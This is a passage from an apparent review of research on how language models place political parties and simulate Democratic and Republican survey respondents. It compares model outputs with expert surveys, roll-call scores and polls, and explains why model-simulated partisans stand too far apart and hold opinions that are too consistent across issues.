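Those distances are hard to check. Political scientists usually locate members of Congress with scores calculated from roll-call votes, and no fixed formula converts those scores into points on the ANES scale. To measure the distances properly, researchers have to ask politicians and voters the same questions, or ask voters how they would have voted on bills that Congress decided.

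Even without that measurement, some placements look too extreme for politicians as well. Llama 2 put Republicans at 7 on health insurance, the end of the scale for leaving medical costs to individuals and private insurers. An average of 7 would require every Republican politician to hold that position, but most support Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people. GPT-4 put Democrats at 2 on the same topic, one step from a government plan that pays all medical and hospital costs. Some Democrats in Congress want such a plan, but the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the party's main health law of recent decades, left most private insurance in place. On women's role, however, GPT-4's score of 1 for Democrats is probably about right for their politicians.

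The objection also affects how to judge the human answers. ANES respondents placed the Republican Party at 5.19. If Republican politicians average about 6, the respondents placed the party too close to the centre, and GPT-4 gave the better answer to the question as ANES words it.

### Yardsticks for a party

Self-placements describe a party's supporters, so researchers need other measures to judge a description of the party itself. Expert surveys are a common choice. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, for example, asks specialists in each European country to place its parties on policy scales, then averages their answers. Roll-call scores place legislators closer together the more often they vote the same way. For the Manifesto Project, coders sort each statement in a party's election manifesto into a policy category, and researchers calculate the party's position from the share of the text in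 each category.

These measures can disagree about the same party, because a party may promise one thing and vote for another. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had a panel of language models place parties from the Middle East and North Africa on political scales. Many of the widest disagreements came from averaging what a party declares with what it does in power. The models agreed closely overall, but Gara warns that this shows only that the scores are reproducible. Models that learned from overlapping text can share a mistake, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it.

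### Asking which of two parties is further right

Researchers can also compare a model with these yardsticks without asking it for a number. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, gave ChatGPT the names of two US senators and asked which was more conservative, then did the same for other pairs. They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each comparison is a match, and the senator whom ChatGPT names as more conservative wins it. Every senator gets a score, λ (lambda), which is related to the results by this formula:

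log(Pr(i beats j) / Pr(j beats i)) = λ(i) − λ(j)

Pr(i beats j) is the probability that the model names senator i as the more conservative of the two. It is 50% if the two senators have equal scores, 73% if i's score is 1 higher, 88% if it is 2 higher, and 98% if it is 4 higher. Software finds the scores that best fit all the model's answers. The resulting scale correlated strongly with existing measures of senators' ideology.

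*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) applies the method to US federal agencies. It uses pairs because the answers do not depend on the unknown scale that a model uses when it generates numbers. This is an advantage for ranking, but it also means that the method skips the step of generating a number, at which GPT-4 answered 6. The paper's prompt asks which agency "is perceived to be more liberal", so the question is explicitly about reputation.

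Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, extended the approach to Europe. They built nine samples of parties, one for each European Parliament election from 1979 to 2019, and paired every party in a sample with every other, including those from other countries. They gave GPT-3.5 only the two parties' names and countries and asked it which was more right-wing. They asked each question seven times and kept the most common answer. Repeated answers agreed about 93% of the time.

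The resulting scale correlated at 0.78 with the experts' placements in 2009, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. It matched voters' placements of the parties somewhat less closely, and scores from manifestos least closely. Part of the disagreement with manifestos comes from how researchers turn the coded text into a left–right score. With one alternative formula, GPT-3.5's scores matched the manifesto scores almost as closely as they matched the experts' placements.

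In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Steven Denney and Matthew DiGiuseppe repeated the test with newer models and all 347,801 pairs. One of the models, JEV, is a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Denney and DiGiuseppe also compared the new scales with voters' placements from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a group of national election surveys.

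| Model | Correlation with experts, average of eight election years | Correlation with voters' placements, 1999–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.877 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.844 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 (Di Leo and colleagues) | 0.772 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.755 | 0.58 to 0.67 |

Newer models do not always do better. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, matches GPT-3.5 or does slightly worse. But the best newer models, given only each party's name and country, rank European parties much as experts do.

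The experts' scores were public before the companies trained the models, so these figures could reflect a model's recall of the survey itself. Denney and DiGiuseppe looked for signs of recall by comparing JEV's scale with manifesto scores, which served as a neutral measure. The correlation was 0.62 for parties that the experts had placed that year and 0.47 for the rest. Recall would produce that gap, but so would a lack of information about the unscored parties, most of which came from countries that the survey had not covered. Di Leo and colleagues searched ten years of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers often use for training, and concluded that the benchmark data were either missing or in a form that a model could not read.

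Voters' placements are of limited use for detecting stereotypes because they record where survey respondents put the parties, not where the parties' supporters stand. A model that had absorbed the public's exaggerations would agree closely with these placements. Expert surveys have a milder version of the same problem. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's scale reflects a party's reputation more than its policies, and suggest that the model and the experts may share some biases.

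### Scoring what politicians write

A model can also place politicians without being told who they are. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave models one short text at a time and asked for a score from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or "NA" if the text had no political content. They averaged the scores to estimate the position of the person or document.

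The US Senate test used 100 tweets by each of 98 senators who served between 2021 and 2023. The best models' average placements of each senator's tweets correlated above 0.90 with roll-call scores from the same period. The agreement also held among senators of the same party, so it did not come only from identifying each senator's party. The models did similarly well on 18 British manifestos that political scientists had coded sentence by sentence, and on 36 European Parliament speeches that crowd workers had coded.

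This is good evidence that models can recognise left-wing and right-wing positions in text. It is weaker evidence about how they place a party when given only the word "Republicans". The Senate scores were based on senators' own writing, so a moderate senator's tweets could move that senator's score towards the centre, whereas a party name alone gives the model nothing to correct its placement in this way.

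### Why a high correlation is not enough

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, but not how far apart they are. Suppose experts place four parties on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and two models place the same parties.

| | Experts | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberals | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Christian Democrats | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
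| Conservatives | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Correlation with experts | – | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Average error | – | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Socialists to Conservatives | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3.6 |

Model X doubles every distance and still has a perfect correlation. Model Y puts the two middle parties in the wrong order and has a lower correlation, although its average error is about a third of Model X's. Even a model that placed the parties in two widely separated groups, at 1, 2, 8 and 9, would have a correlation of 0.92. Its rank correlation, which compares only the order, would be 1.

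Comparing parties in pairs does not solve this. If a model always picks the party that is further right, the Conservatives win three matches, the Christian Democrats two, the Liberals one and the Socialists none. Those results are the same whether the parties stand where the experts put them or where Model X puts them. The basic Bradley–Terry method cannot give finite scores here, because raising an undefeated party's score always improves the fit. Wu and colleagues used a modified version that gives finite scores, but it cannot recover distances that the answers do not contain.

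In practice a model is unsure about some pairs, and its uncertainty carries information about how far apart they are. GPT-6 Luna was rarely unsure in Denney and DiGiuseppe's test, where 74% of its probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, compared with 18% for JEV. A model can also be unsure because it knows little about either party, so two obscure parties may end up close together on the scale even if their policies differ.

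Roll-call votes in Switzerland show how much a correlation can hide. Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, calculated scores for 225 members of the National Council, the lower house, from a random sample of 1,000 votes between 2015 and 2019. They then asked several models to predict the scores. This is how GPT-5 compared with two simple guesses:

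| Method | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Give every member the overall average | 2.29 | – |
| Give every member their party's average | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Assigning every member their party's average score, which is a stereotype, gives a rank correlation of 0.97. A high correlation across a whole parliament may therefore show only that a model can tell the parties apart. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5, because the party averages came from the true scores and GPT-5 had to infer the units of the scale. The three examples cut GPT-5's average error by almost a fifth but left its rank correlation unchanged, so they improved its estimates of distance without improving its ordering of members.

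Yuan and colleagues' best method, which also gave the model facts about each member's party, committees and other roles, made errors both away from and towards the centre. It put the Greens further left than they had voted, and Social Democrats too far to the right. The researchers explain that the Greens have a reputation for standing to the left of the Social Democrats, but often voted closer to the centre in those years to keep their allies there. The model seems to have exaggerated the Greens' position based on that reputation. Confusion with voters can't explain this error, because it concerns politicians.

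### Evidence that models know order better than distance

Yousef Attia and Jarosław Chudziak tested both kinds of knowledge in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* in November 2026. They asked seven models about how strongly eight parties in Japan and South Korea emphasised issues such as the military or environmental protection in their manifestos. In some questions, the models had to rate one party's emphasis on a scale from "not really addressed" to "a core priority". In others, they had to pick which of a country's four main parties emphasised an issue most and which least. Attia and Chudziak checked the answers against the Manifesto Project's coding.

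The models correctly named the party with the most emphasis 58.1% of the time, while always naming the same party would have scored 22.2%. They gave the right level for a single party only 22.4% of the time, while always giving the same level would have scored 37.9%. Part of this shortfall comes from the roughly 14% of cases in which models said they did not know, but leaving those out raises accuracy only to about 26%.

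The models tended to exaggerate how high a priority an issue was. They called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the true share was 33.7%. The order implied by their levels was still about as accurate as the order they gave when asked to compare the parties directly. When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6%, which shows that the models could use the scale, but not that they could work out the levels themselves.

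Attia and Chudziak suggest that the training text is responsible. Writers often say that one party cares more about welfare than another, but almost never say what percentage of its manifesto is about welfare. If that is right, it matters a great deal for the United States, because readers already know the order of its two parties. A placement can give them new information only about the distance between the parties, which models seem to estimate less accurately.

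This result may not apply to Democrats and Republicans. The study measured emphasis rather than left–right position, and models' training data includes far more about the two American parties than about Japanese parties, including reported poll numbers. Models also don't always exaggerate the distance between parties. Attia and Chudziak cite 2025 work by Caliskan and colleagues in which models' estimates of party positions were less extreme than those of human coders.

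In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) had three models score every sentence in manifestos from the 2024 European election for its support for environmental protection and climate policy. They then compared the averages with expert placements for 25 parties. The models ranked the parties in much the same order as the experts did, but scored them as greener. Corti and Siraj attribute the difference to the gap between what parties promise and what they do in office. The scoring method may also have contributed, because the scale had no separate neutral midpoint and the averages left out sentences on other subjects. If the error shifted every party by the same amount in the same direction, it would not change the distances between them.

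### Three questions for one model

A fairly simple experiment could separate a correct description of politicians from a stereotype of voters. Researchers would ask the same model about the Republican Party, about Republican members of Congress and about the average Republican voter, and do the same for Democrats. Each question needs its own conversation, since a model that sees all three together may spread its answers out merely because the wording invites a contrast. The questions should also name a year. If GPT-4's original answer of 6 is the starting point, the two explanations predict roughly these results on the ideology scale:

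| Question about | If "Republicans" meant politicians | If the model stereotypes voters |
|---|---|---|
| The Republican Party | About 6 | About 6 |
| Republican members of Congress | About 6 | About 6 or higher |
| The average Republican voter | About 5.1 | About 6 |

Only the last row can distinguish between the explanations. An answer near 5.1 would mean the earlier comparison used the wrong benchmark. An answer near 6 would exaggerate voters' position, even if the same number were correct for Congress. A result in between is quite possible and would show how much of the original gap each explanation accounts for.

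Human respondents should get the same three questions. Including topics on which the parties' voters barely differ, such as women's role, would also help. A model that reuses the number for "conservative" would give nearly the same answer to every question, whichever group it named.

Jeoung and colleagues' political questions cannot settle the matter because none of them specified politicians or voters. Their moral questionnaire is a little more informative. Its questions include whether all children need to learn respect for authority and whether a soldier should obey an order he disagrees with. These questions apply more naturally to people than to a party in Congress, yet GPT-4 still overstated ordinary Republicans' concern for loyalty and authority. Some exaggeration therefore seems to remain even when "Republicans" is less likely to mean politicians, although the prompts used the same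 ambiguous word. Persona prompts remove most of that ambiguity by telling the model to answer as an individual voter.

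## Simulated Democrats and Republicans compared with real ones

When a model answers as an individual voter, such as a 45-year-old woman who calls herself a weak Republican, researchers can compare its answers directly with what real Republicans said about their own views. With many personas, they can compare how much answers vary within each party as well as the average answers.

Simulated partisans usually stand further apart than real ones. They also agree too much with members of their own party, and their views on different issues are too consistent with each other.

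### Early samples from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made the idea popular with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They turned the profiles of respondents from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 ANES studies into short first-person texts. Each text gave the person's race, gender, age, party, ideology, interest in politics and a few other facts, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They then recorded how likely GPT-3 was to continue with each candidate's name.

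They called this silicon sampling. People who write on the internet don't represent the population, so a model's unprompted answers won't either. Silicon sampling takes the mix of people from the survey instead:

P(vote) = sum over all profiles of P(vote | profile) × P(profile)

The survey supplies P(profile), and the model has to supply only P(vote | profile), the way people with a given profile vote.

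GPT-3's overall vote shares were fairly close to those of the real respondents. It put Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 at 43.2%, compared with 47.7% among the respondents. Its estimate was about one point too low for Mitt Romney in 2012 and six points too high for Trump in 2020, an election held after its training data ended. The next table shows how often GPT-3 picked the candidate a respondent had voted for.

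| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The figure for strong partisans is less impressive than it looks, because assuming that they always vote for their own party would probably be about as accurate. The scoring also hides defections, because Argyle and colleagues counted any probability above 50% as a definite vote. If GPT-3 gives a certain type of weak Republican a 70% chance of voting for Trump, every persona of that type is counted as a Trump voter, even though 30% should have defected.

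A similar exercise by Bisbee and colleagues in 2024 went less well. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main problems: the simulated answers varied too little, some relationships between variables changed, and the results shifted with the wording of the prompt and with updates to the model.

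Partisans simulated by GPT-3.5 defected to the other party less often than real ones did. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) had the model answer as 5,441 personas whose traits matched the 2020 ANES sample as a group. About 57% of them chose Joe Biden in an average run, compared with 59% of the real respondents. But when each party was simulated separately, 99.96% of Democrats chose Biden and 99.22% of Republicans chose Trump, more than in the real sample. The overall total can still be accurate because defectors from the two parties cancel out. If the parties are equally large and 5% of each votes for the other side, removing every defector leaves the national result unchanged.

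The sample did worse on issues, matching the overall distribution of real answers on only one question out of ten. On same-sex marriage, the answers by party were:

| Answer | Real Democrats | Simulated Democrats | Real Republicans | Simulated Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow marriage | 86% | 99.9% | 51% | 40% |
| Civil unions only | 8% | 0.1% | 28% | 57% |
| No legal recognition | 6% | 0% | 21% | 4% |

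The gap between the parties in support for marriage was 35 points among real partisans and 60 among those simulated by GPT-3.5. But the simulated Republicans were not more conservative overall. With the three answers scored 1, 2 and 3, real Republicans average 1.70 and simulated ones 1.64. The averages are close even though a fifth of real Republicans oppose any legal recognition and almost no simulated ones do.

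Simulated Democrats and Republicans aren't always further apart than real ones. Support for admitting refugees was 98% among simulated Democrats, compared with 74% among real ones, and 59% among simulated Republicans, compared with 35% among real ones. The gap between the parties therefore stayed about the same. Sun and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's training to avoid harmful statements pushed both simulated groups towards inoffensive answers.

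### Three surveys and three current models

The fullest comparison comes from Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They used three American surveys:

- A policy survey of 622 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It had 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes.
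- The 2024 General Social Survey (GSS), a national random sample, from which they took 856 people and 12 questions. The subjects were redistribution, crime and guns, abortion and sexual morality, civil liberties, and confidence in institutions.
- A spending survey in which 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas, with one question for each.

The models were Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba, Gemma 4 26B from Google and GPT-6.1-Sol from OpenAI. Each persona had the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real respondent. With Qwen and Gemma, the researchers asked one question at a time, read the probability the model gave each permitted answer, and drew one answer at random according to those probabilities. They gave GPT-6.1-Sol only the policy survey.

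Each figure below is the value in the simulated sample divided by the value among real respondents, so 1 means the two are equal. The last row compares two separate groups of real respondents, which shows how far chance alone can move the figures.

| Model and survey | Party gap | Within-party spread | Variance explained by party | Correlation across issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, policy | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 | 1.73 |
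| Qwen, GSS | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 | 2.36 |
| Qwen, spending | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 | 1.58 |
| Gemma, policy | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, GSS | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 | 3.23 |
| Gemma, spending | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 | 2.04 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, policy | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 | 4.65 |
| Two human groups | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 | 0.98–1.08 |

Simulated Democrats and Republicans stood 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as real ones. When Jeoung and colleagues asked GPT-4 to place the parties directly, it exaggerated more, with a total gap 2.9 times the real one. The models and questions differ too much to say whether the persona format explains the smaller exaggeration.

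Timing may explain some of the extra width in the simulated party gaps. The published prompts give no year, so a model presumably answers as a recent partisan, while the policy and spending data come from studies published in 2018 and 2017, respectively. The GSS answers date from 2024, and both models tested on all three surveys had their smallest party gap on the GSS. But Qwen's gap there was still 39% too wide, and Gemma's was 56% too wide.

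Bang and colleagues measure the spread of answers within each party by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one member's answer and the party's average. Gemma's personas had about 60% of the spread of real party members, and GPT-6.1-Sol's had 41%.

Qwen looks much better at 83% to 91%, but part of its spread is noise. The researchers compared repeated answers from the same persona with answers real people gave ten days apart. After they adjusted Qwen's answers to match each party's real totals on the policy survey, its personas were only about half as consistent as people. Some of the variety in Qwen's sample therefore comes from the same persona answering differently on different draws, whereas real party members differ from one another and mostly keep the same positions.

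**Variance explained by party** is the share of the variation in people's answers that their party accounts for. It would be 100% if everyone in a party gave the same answer and the two parties gave different ones. On the policy survey, GPT-6.1-Sol's share was 7.56 times the human share. The model's share can't exceed 100%, so the human share must be below about 13%, and most of the variation in real people's answers is within parties.

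This measure depends on both the party gap and the spread. For two parties of equal size:

share explained = (gap ÷ 2)² ÷ ((gap ÷ 2)² + spread²)

If real Democrats and Republicans were 1 point apart on average, with a spread of 1.5 points within each party, party would explain 10% of the variance. Multiplying the gap by 2.23 and the spread by 0.41, as in GPT-6.1-Sol's results, raises that share to 77%, an increase of about 7.7 times. This is close to the published increase of 7.56 times, so the published figure reflects the combined effect of the wider gap and narrower spread and is not separate evidence of a further error.

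**Correlation across issues.** Bang and colleagues measured how well answers to a question on one subject, such as climate policy, predicted answers to a question on another, such as veterans' health care. These correlations were 1.6 to 4.7 times as strong in the simulated samples as among real people. Correlations between questions on the same subject, which are already high among real people, were 1.2 to 2.4 times as strong in the simulated samples.

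GPT-6.1-Sol was the furthest from real people on all four measures, so these results give no sign that more capable models simulate partisans more accurately. However, it answered all 14 questions in a single reply, and its earlier answers may have made the later ones more consistent with them. This can't explain the general pattern, because Gemma answered each question separately and made the same errors to a lesser degree. The single reply also doesn't clearly make the comparison unfair, since real respondents answer a questionnaire in one sitting. Finding out how much it contributed would require a run with one question per call.

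### The same averages with less variety

A simulated sample can place both parties correctly on an ideological scale and still misrepresent them. In an imaginary town of Blues and Reds, a poll asks eight residents what they want to do with the library and bus budgets, from 1 (spend far more) to 5 (close the service). Each pair of numbers below is one resident's answers, with the library first.

| | Real residents | Simulated residents |
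|---|---|---|
| Reds | 5 and 4, 2 and 3, 4 and 2, 3 and 5 | 4 and 4, 4 and 3, 3 and 4, 3 and 3 |
| Blues | 4 and 3, 1 and 2, 3 and 1, 2 and 4 | 3 and 3, 3 and 2, 2 and 3, 2 and 2 |
| Red average, both questions | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Blue average, both questions | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Party gap | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Within-party spread | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| Variance explained by party | 17% | 50% |
| Correlation between the questions | 0.17 | 0.50 |

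The simulation gets every average right, so it shows no exaggeration by the usual measure. Its only error is that members of each party are too close to their party's average. As a result, it has no Reds who would spend more on the library or Blues who would cut spending on it. Party explains three times as much of the variance as it should, and the link between the two questions is three times too strong.

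Bang and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on Qwen and Gemma. They adjusted the simulated answers until the share of each party choosing each option matched a real sample on every question, which corrected both the averages and the spread. The correlations across issues were still too strong, at 1.13 to 1.33 times the human level for Qwen and 1.45 to 2.03 times for Gemma. Qwen's error had looked smaller than it was partly because its personas answered inconsistently. When the researchers also made them answer about as consistently as people do, Qwen's correlations rose to between 1.46 and 1.66 times the human level.

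The researchers also built a sample without a language model by drawing each answer independently from the real distribution for the respondent's party. Correlations across issues in this sample were only 45% to 66% of the human level. Real people's opinions are thus more correlated than party membership alone would make them, because some party members lean further left or right than others on several issues at once. Personas' opinions are more correlated still. A likely reason is that their profiles include an ideological label, and a persona labeled "liberal" or "conservative" gives the matching answer across issues.

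### Most citizens are not consistent ideologues

Political scientists have long argued that ordinary people's opinions are only loosely connected. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used the word "constraint" for how well we can predict a person's other attitudes from one we already know. Politicians' attitudes are highly constrained, so a legislator who insists on balanced budgets and tax cuts will very probably oppose expanding welfare.

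Converse argued that when a legislator supports tax cuts and opposes welfare, observers wrongly assume that the legislator's voters hold both views too. Someone may vote for that legislator out of enthusiasm for tax cuts and have no objection to welfare. Among American adults at the time, those who favoured more government welfare services were more insistent on cutting taxes, even if important things had to wait.

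Political opinions rarely follow logically from one another. A person's view of climate policy, for example, doesn't imply any particular view of how the government should care for veterans. In Converse's account, a very small number of people combine such ideas into packages, which others learn from them. People have to learn which opinions are supposed to go together before they can hold the full package, and many never receive that information or pay much attention to it.

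Newer research broadly supports him. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, report that ordinary voters' opinions are still only weakly correlated across policy areas. They cite an estimate by Freeder, Lenz and Turney that about 20% to 40% of the American public hold constrained opinions, and Ahler and Broockman's finding that people who look centrist on average often support many policies that are not moderate. For example, a person who wants much higher taxes on the rich and a near-total ban on immigration would look moderate if a researcher averaged the two answers.

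In their own experiments, Coppock and Green gave people information that changed their opinion on one issue and looked for changes on related issues. They found little or none, even among political elites, whose opinions are much more consistent.

Converse's critics argue that constraint has grown since the 1960s, though some evidence suggests the increase is limited to the most politically active. This doesn't affect the comparison with Bang and colleagues' surveys, which are all recent enough to include most of any such growth.

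People also misread questions or tick the wrong box, which makes their opinions look less connected than they are. The policy survey allows a rough check of this, because people answered it again ten days later. Their old and new answers correlated at 0.65 to 0.75, depending on how partisan they were. The standard correction for that much error would raise the human correlations across issues by a third to a half. Gemma's correlations on the same survey were 2.8 times the human ones and GPT-6.1-Sol's were 4.65 times, so careless answers explain only part of the excess. Qwen's were 1.73 times the human ones, which is closer to what error could produce, but Qwen's answers contain more noise than people's do.

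A sample of consistent ideologues is therefore a stereotype, even when each average is accurate. Some partisans, notably politicians and activists, do hold the full set of their party's opinions, but the sample exaggerates how many do. American partisans seem to make the same mistake when researchers ask them about the whole range of opinion in each party.

Bang and colleagues cite a similar finding from outside party politics. In Shi and Haupt (2026), simulated philosophers' views were too strongly correlated from one question to another. The tendency to make members of a group too coherent may therefore not come only from what models have learned about Democrats and Republicans.

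### Simulations of feelings and friendships

Several other studies from 2026 found that simulated partisans were too extreme. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), chatbots expressed stronger environmental views than the partisans they represented. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), personas running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini took part in a simulated social network and rated how warmly they felt towards each party. When the personas had full profiles, the gap between their ratings of the two parties was larger than in the real survey. Removing partisan details from the profiles narrowed the gap, and removing more of them made it smaller than in the survey.

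Models also make different kinds of mistakes. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) describes simulated social networks built from the profiles of people in an ANES study of social media. Some models gave the simulated people more contacts in their own party, and fewer in the other, than the real people reported. Other models mainly gave everyone too few Republican contacts, which is an error in how often one party appears rather than in how far apart the parties are.

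### When simulated answers come close

The best early result came from a test that gave the personas much more information. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's real answers to eleven questions from the 2016 ANES and asked it to predict the twelfth, repeating this for each question. They measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). On average, the associations in the GPT-3 data differed from the human ones by only 0.026.

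The two studies used very different tests, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the findings of Bang and colleagues. GPT-3 was given eleven answers from a real person, with that person's inconsistencies, and each association was between a real answer and a simulated one. In the newer study, the models generated every answer from a profile, so both answers in each pair could follow the same party line.

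The type of model may also matter, because GPT-3 was a base model and the newer three are chat models. The style of prompt doesn't explain the better result. Bang and colleagues also wrote first-person backstories for Qwen and Gemma, like those of Argyle and colleagues. These backstories produced a wider party gap than the plain profiles in all four comparisons on the GSS and the spending survey, with the answers processed the same way.

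Giving a model a person's real answers helps it predict their other answers, but doesn't make this easy. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 21 ANES respondents on that person's answers to 67 policy questions, then tested it on 12 others. Their best method had a macro-F1 score, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, of 45, where random guessing would score 33. For 18 candidates in the Swiss national elections, it scored 71, where guessing would score 50.

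Berdoz and colleagues think the Swiss task was easier mainly because it had only two possible answers and the ANES task had three. Another possible reason, based on Converse's distinction between politicians and the public, is that candidates' opinions are more constrained, so each answer helps more in predicting the next.

Taday Morocho and colleagues gave two small open models the gender, age, education, job, income, religion and ethnicity of American respondents to the World Values Survey, but not their party. Across 31 questions, these personas did not clearly improve the models' answers overall compared with using no persona, and they often made the answers worse. The models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, are weak by current standards, but the result fits a simple account of persona prompts, in which demographic facts give the model too little information and a party label leads it to fill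 in nearly everything else.

Adding detail about the simulated person does not always fix these errors. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), each of 176 simulated Republicans had the age, gender, race, trust in the media and strength of party identity of a real participant, but the model still overestimated how well its rewritten news stories would work on Republicans. Details seem to help most when they show how a person differs from the usual pattern. Interviews with the people being simulated can supply this information. Bang and colleagues' proposed remedy imitates it by giving each persona lasting disagreements with its party.

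Models also describe the distribution of a group's answers more accurately than they simulate it, according to a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues that Bang and colleagues cite. A model can apparently report that a fifth of a party dissents, yet give the majority view nearly every time when it answers as one member after another. The majority view may be the best guess for each member, but the combined answers leave out nearly all the dissenters.

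*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) recommends simulated samples for pilot and exploratory studies. They are useful for finding a confusing question or a rough difference between groups before a researcher pays for a real survey. They are a poor guide to how many people that survey needs, because a sample with too little variety makes small differences look easy to detect.

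## What simulated partisans believe about the other party

Real Democrats and Republicans are often wrong about each other. A model answering as a Republican should therefore make errors about Democrats in the same direction as real Republicans, and by about as much, whereas a model asked to place the parties directly should be accurate.

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a model that answers as Republicans themselves would and one that answers as outsiders expect Republicans to. The two answers are usually the same on tax cuts, since most people know roughly what Republicans think about them, but they differ on feelings about the other party. Americans tend to overestimate how much their opponents dislike them, so a model that answers as outsiders expect should produce Republicans who are too hostile to Democrats.

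### Three gaps between real partisans

Kang and colleagues took their human benchmarks from three existing surveys. The first, a Pew Research Center survey from 2022, included 1,886 Democrats and 1,551 Republicans. It asked whether members of each party are more or less moral, hard-working, open-minded, intelligent and honest than other Americans, with five possible answers for each trait. The **hostility gap** is the difference between the rating a party gets from its own members and from the other party's members. It was 1.63 points for Democrats and 1.61 for Republicans.

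The **subversion gap** is the difference between how willing partisans think their opponents are to undermine democracy and how willing those opponents say they are. It comes from a 2021 survey by Braley and colleagues, which asked 1,536 partisans whether they would support six ways of bending democracy in their party's favour, such as cutting the number of voting stations in the other party's towns or using violence to block its laws. The survey also asked whether most people in the other party would do the same. The gap was 0.45 for Democrats and 0.40 for Republicans, probably on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, each gap is a little more than one step on the survey's four-answer scale.

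A meta-perception is a belief about what other people think. In a 2018 survey by Moore-Berg and colleagues, 1,053 partisans rated how warmly they felt towards each party and guessed how the other side would answer. The **meta-perception gap** measures how far those guesses exaggerate the other side's feelings. It was 1.18 for Republicans and, relative to the spread of the answers, about as large for Democrats.

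Only the subversion and meta-perception gaps involve beliefs that a survey can check. No survey can establish how honest Democrats are, so the hostility gap shows how strongly partisans disagree but not who is mistaken. Even the subversion gap is a little uncertain, because people may be reluctant to admit they would support violence.

### Short descriptions and invented life stories

Kang and colleagues tested five base models with two main kinds of persona. The short ones listed facts such as age, race, income and party, either as questions and answers or as a few sentences beginning "I am" or "You are". The long ones were invented life stories, in which a base model answered ten open-ended interview questions as an imaginary person. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained stray text such as computer code. The researchers produced about 41,000 interviews,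 averaging about 2,100 words, and matched the imaginary people to real respondents by demographic traits and party.

They also tested GPT-4o, a chat model, with an existing method in which the model writes expert notes about a person and then reasons to an answer. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the five base models and both parties. Where a cell has two figures joined by "and", the first is for Democrats and the second is for Republicans.

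| | Hostility gap | Subversion gap | Meta-perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 and 1.61 | 0.45 and 0.40 | 1.18 (Republicans) |
| Short descriptions | 0.05 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.37 | −1.51 to 4.50 |
| Interview life stories | 0.70 to 1.32 | 0.16 to 0.41 | 0.23 to 2.72 |
| GPT-4o with expert notes | 1.26 and 1.49 | 0.46 and 0.50 | −0.17 and 0.41 |

Every base model produced hostility and subversion gaps that were smaller than the human gaps, whichever description it received. The life stories brought the personas closer to real people, but the largest hostility gap was still only 82% of the human one.

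The party label often had little effect on the simulated partisans. When Mistral Small received the facts as questions and answers, its Democrats and Republicans gave Democrats nearly the same ratings, 0.05 apart. This differs from the failure the outsider's picture predicts, in which the short descriptions call up a caricature and make the simulated partisans too hostile.

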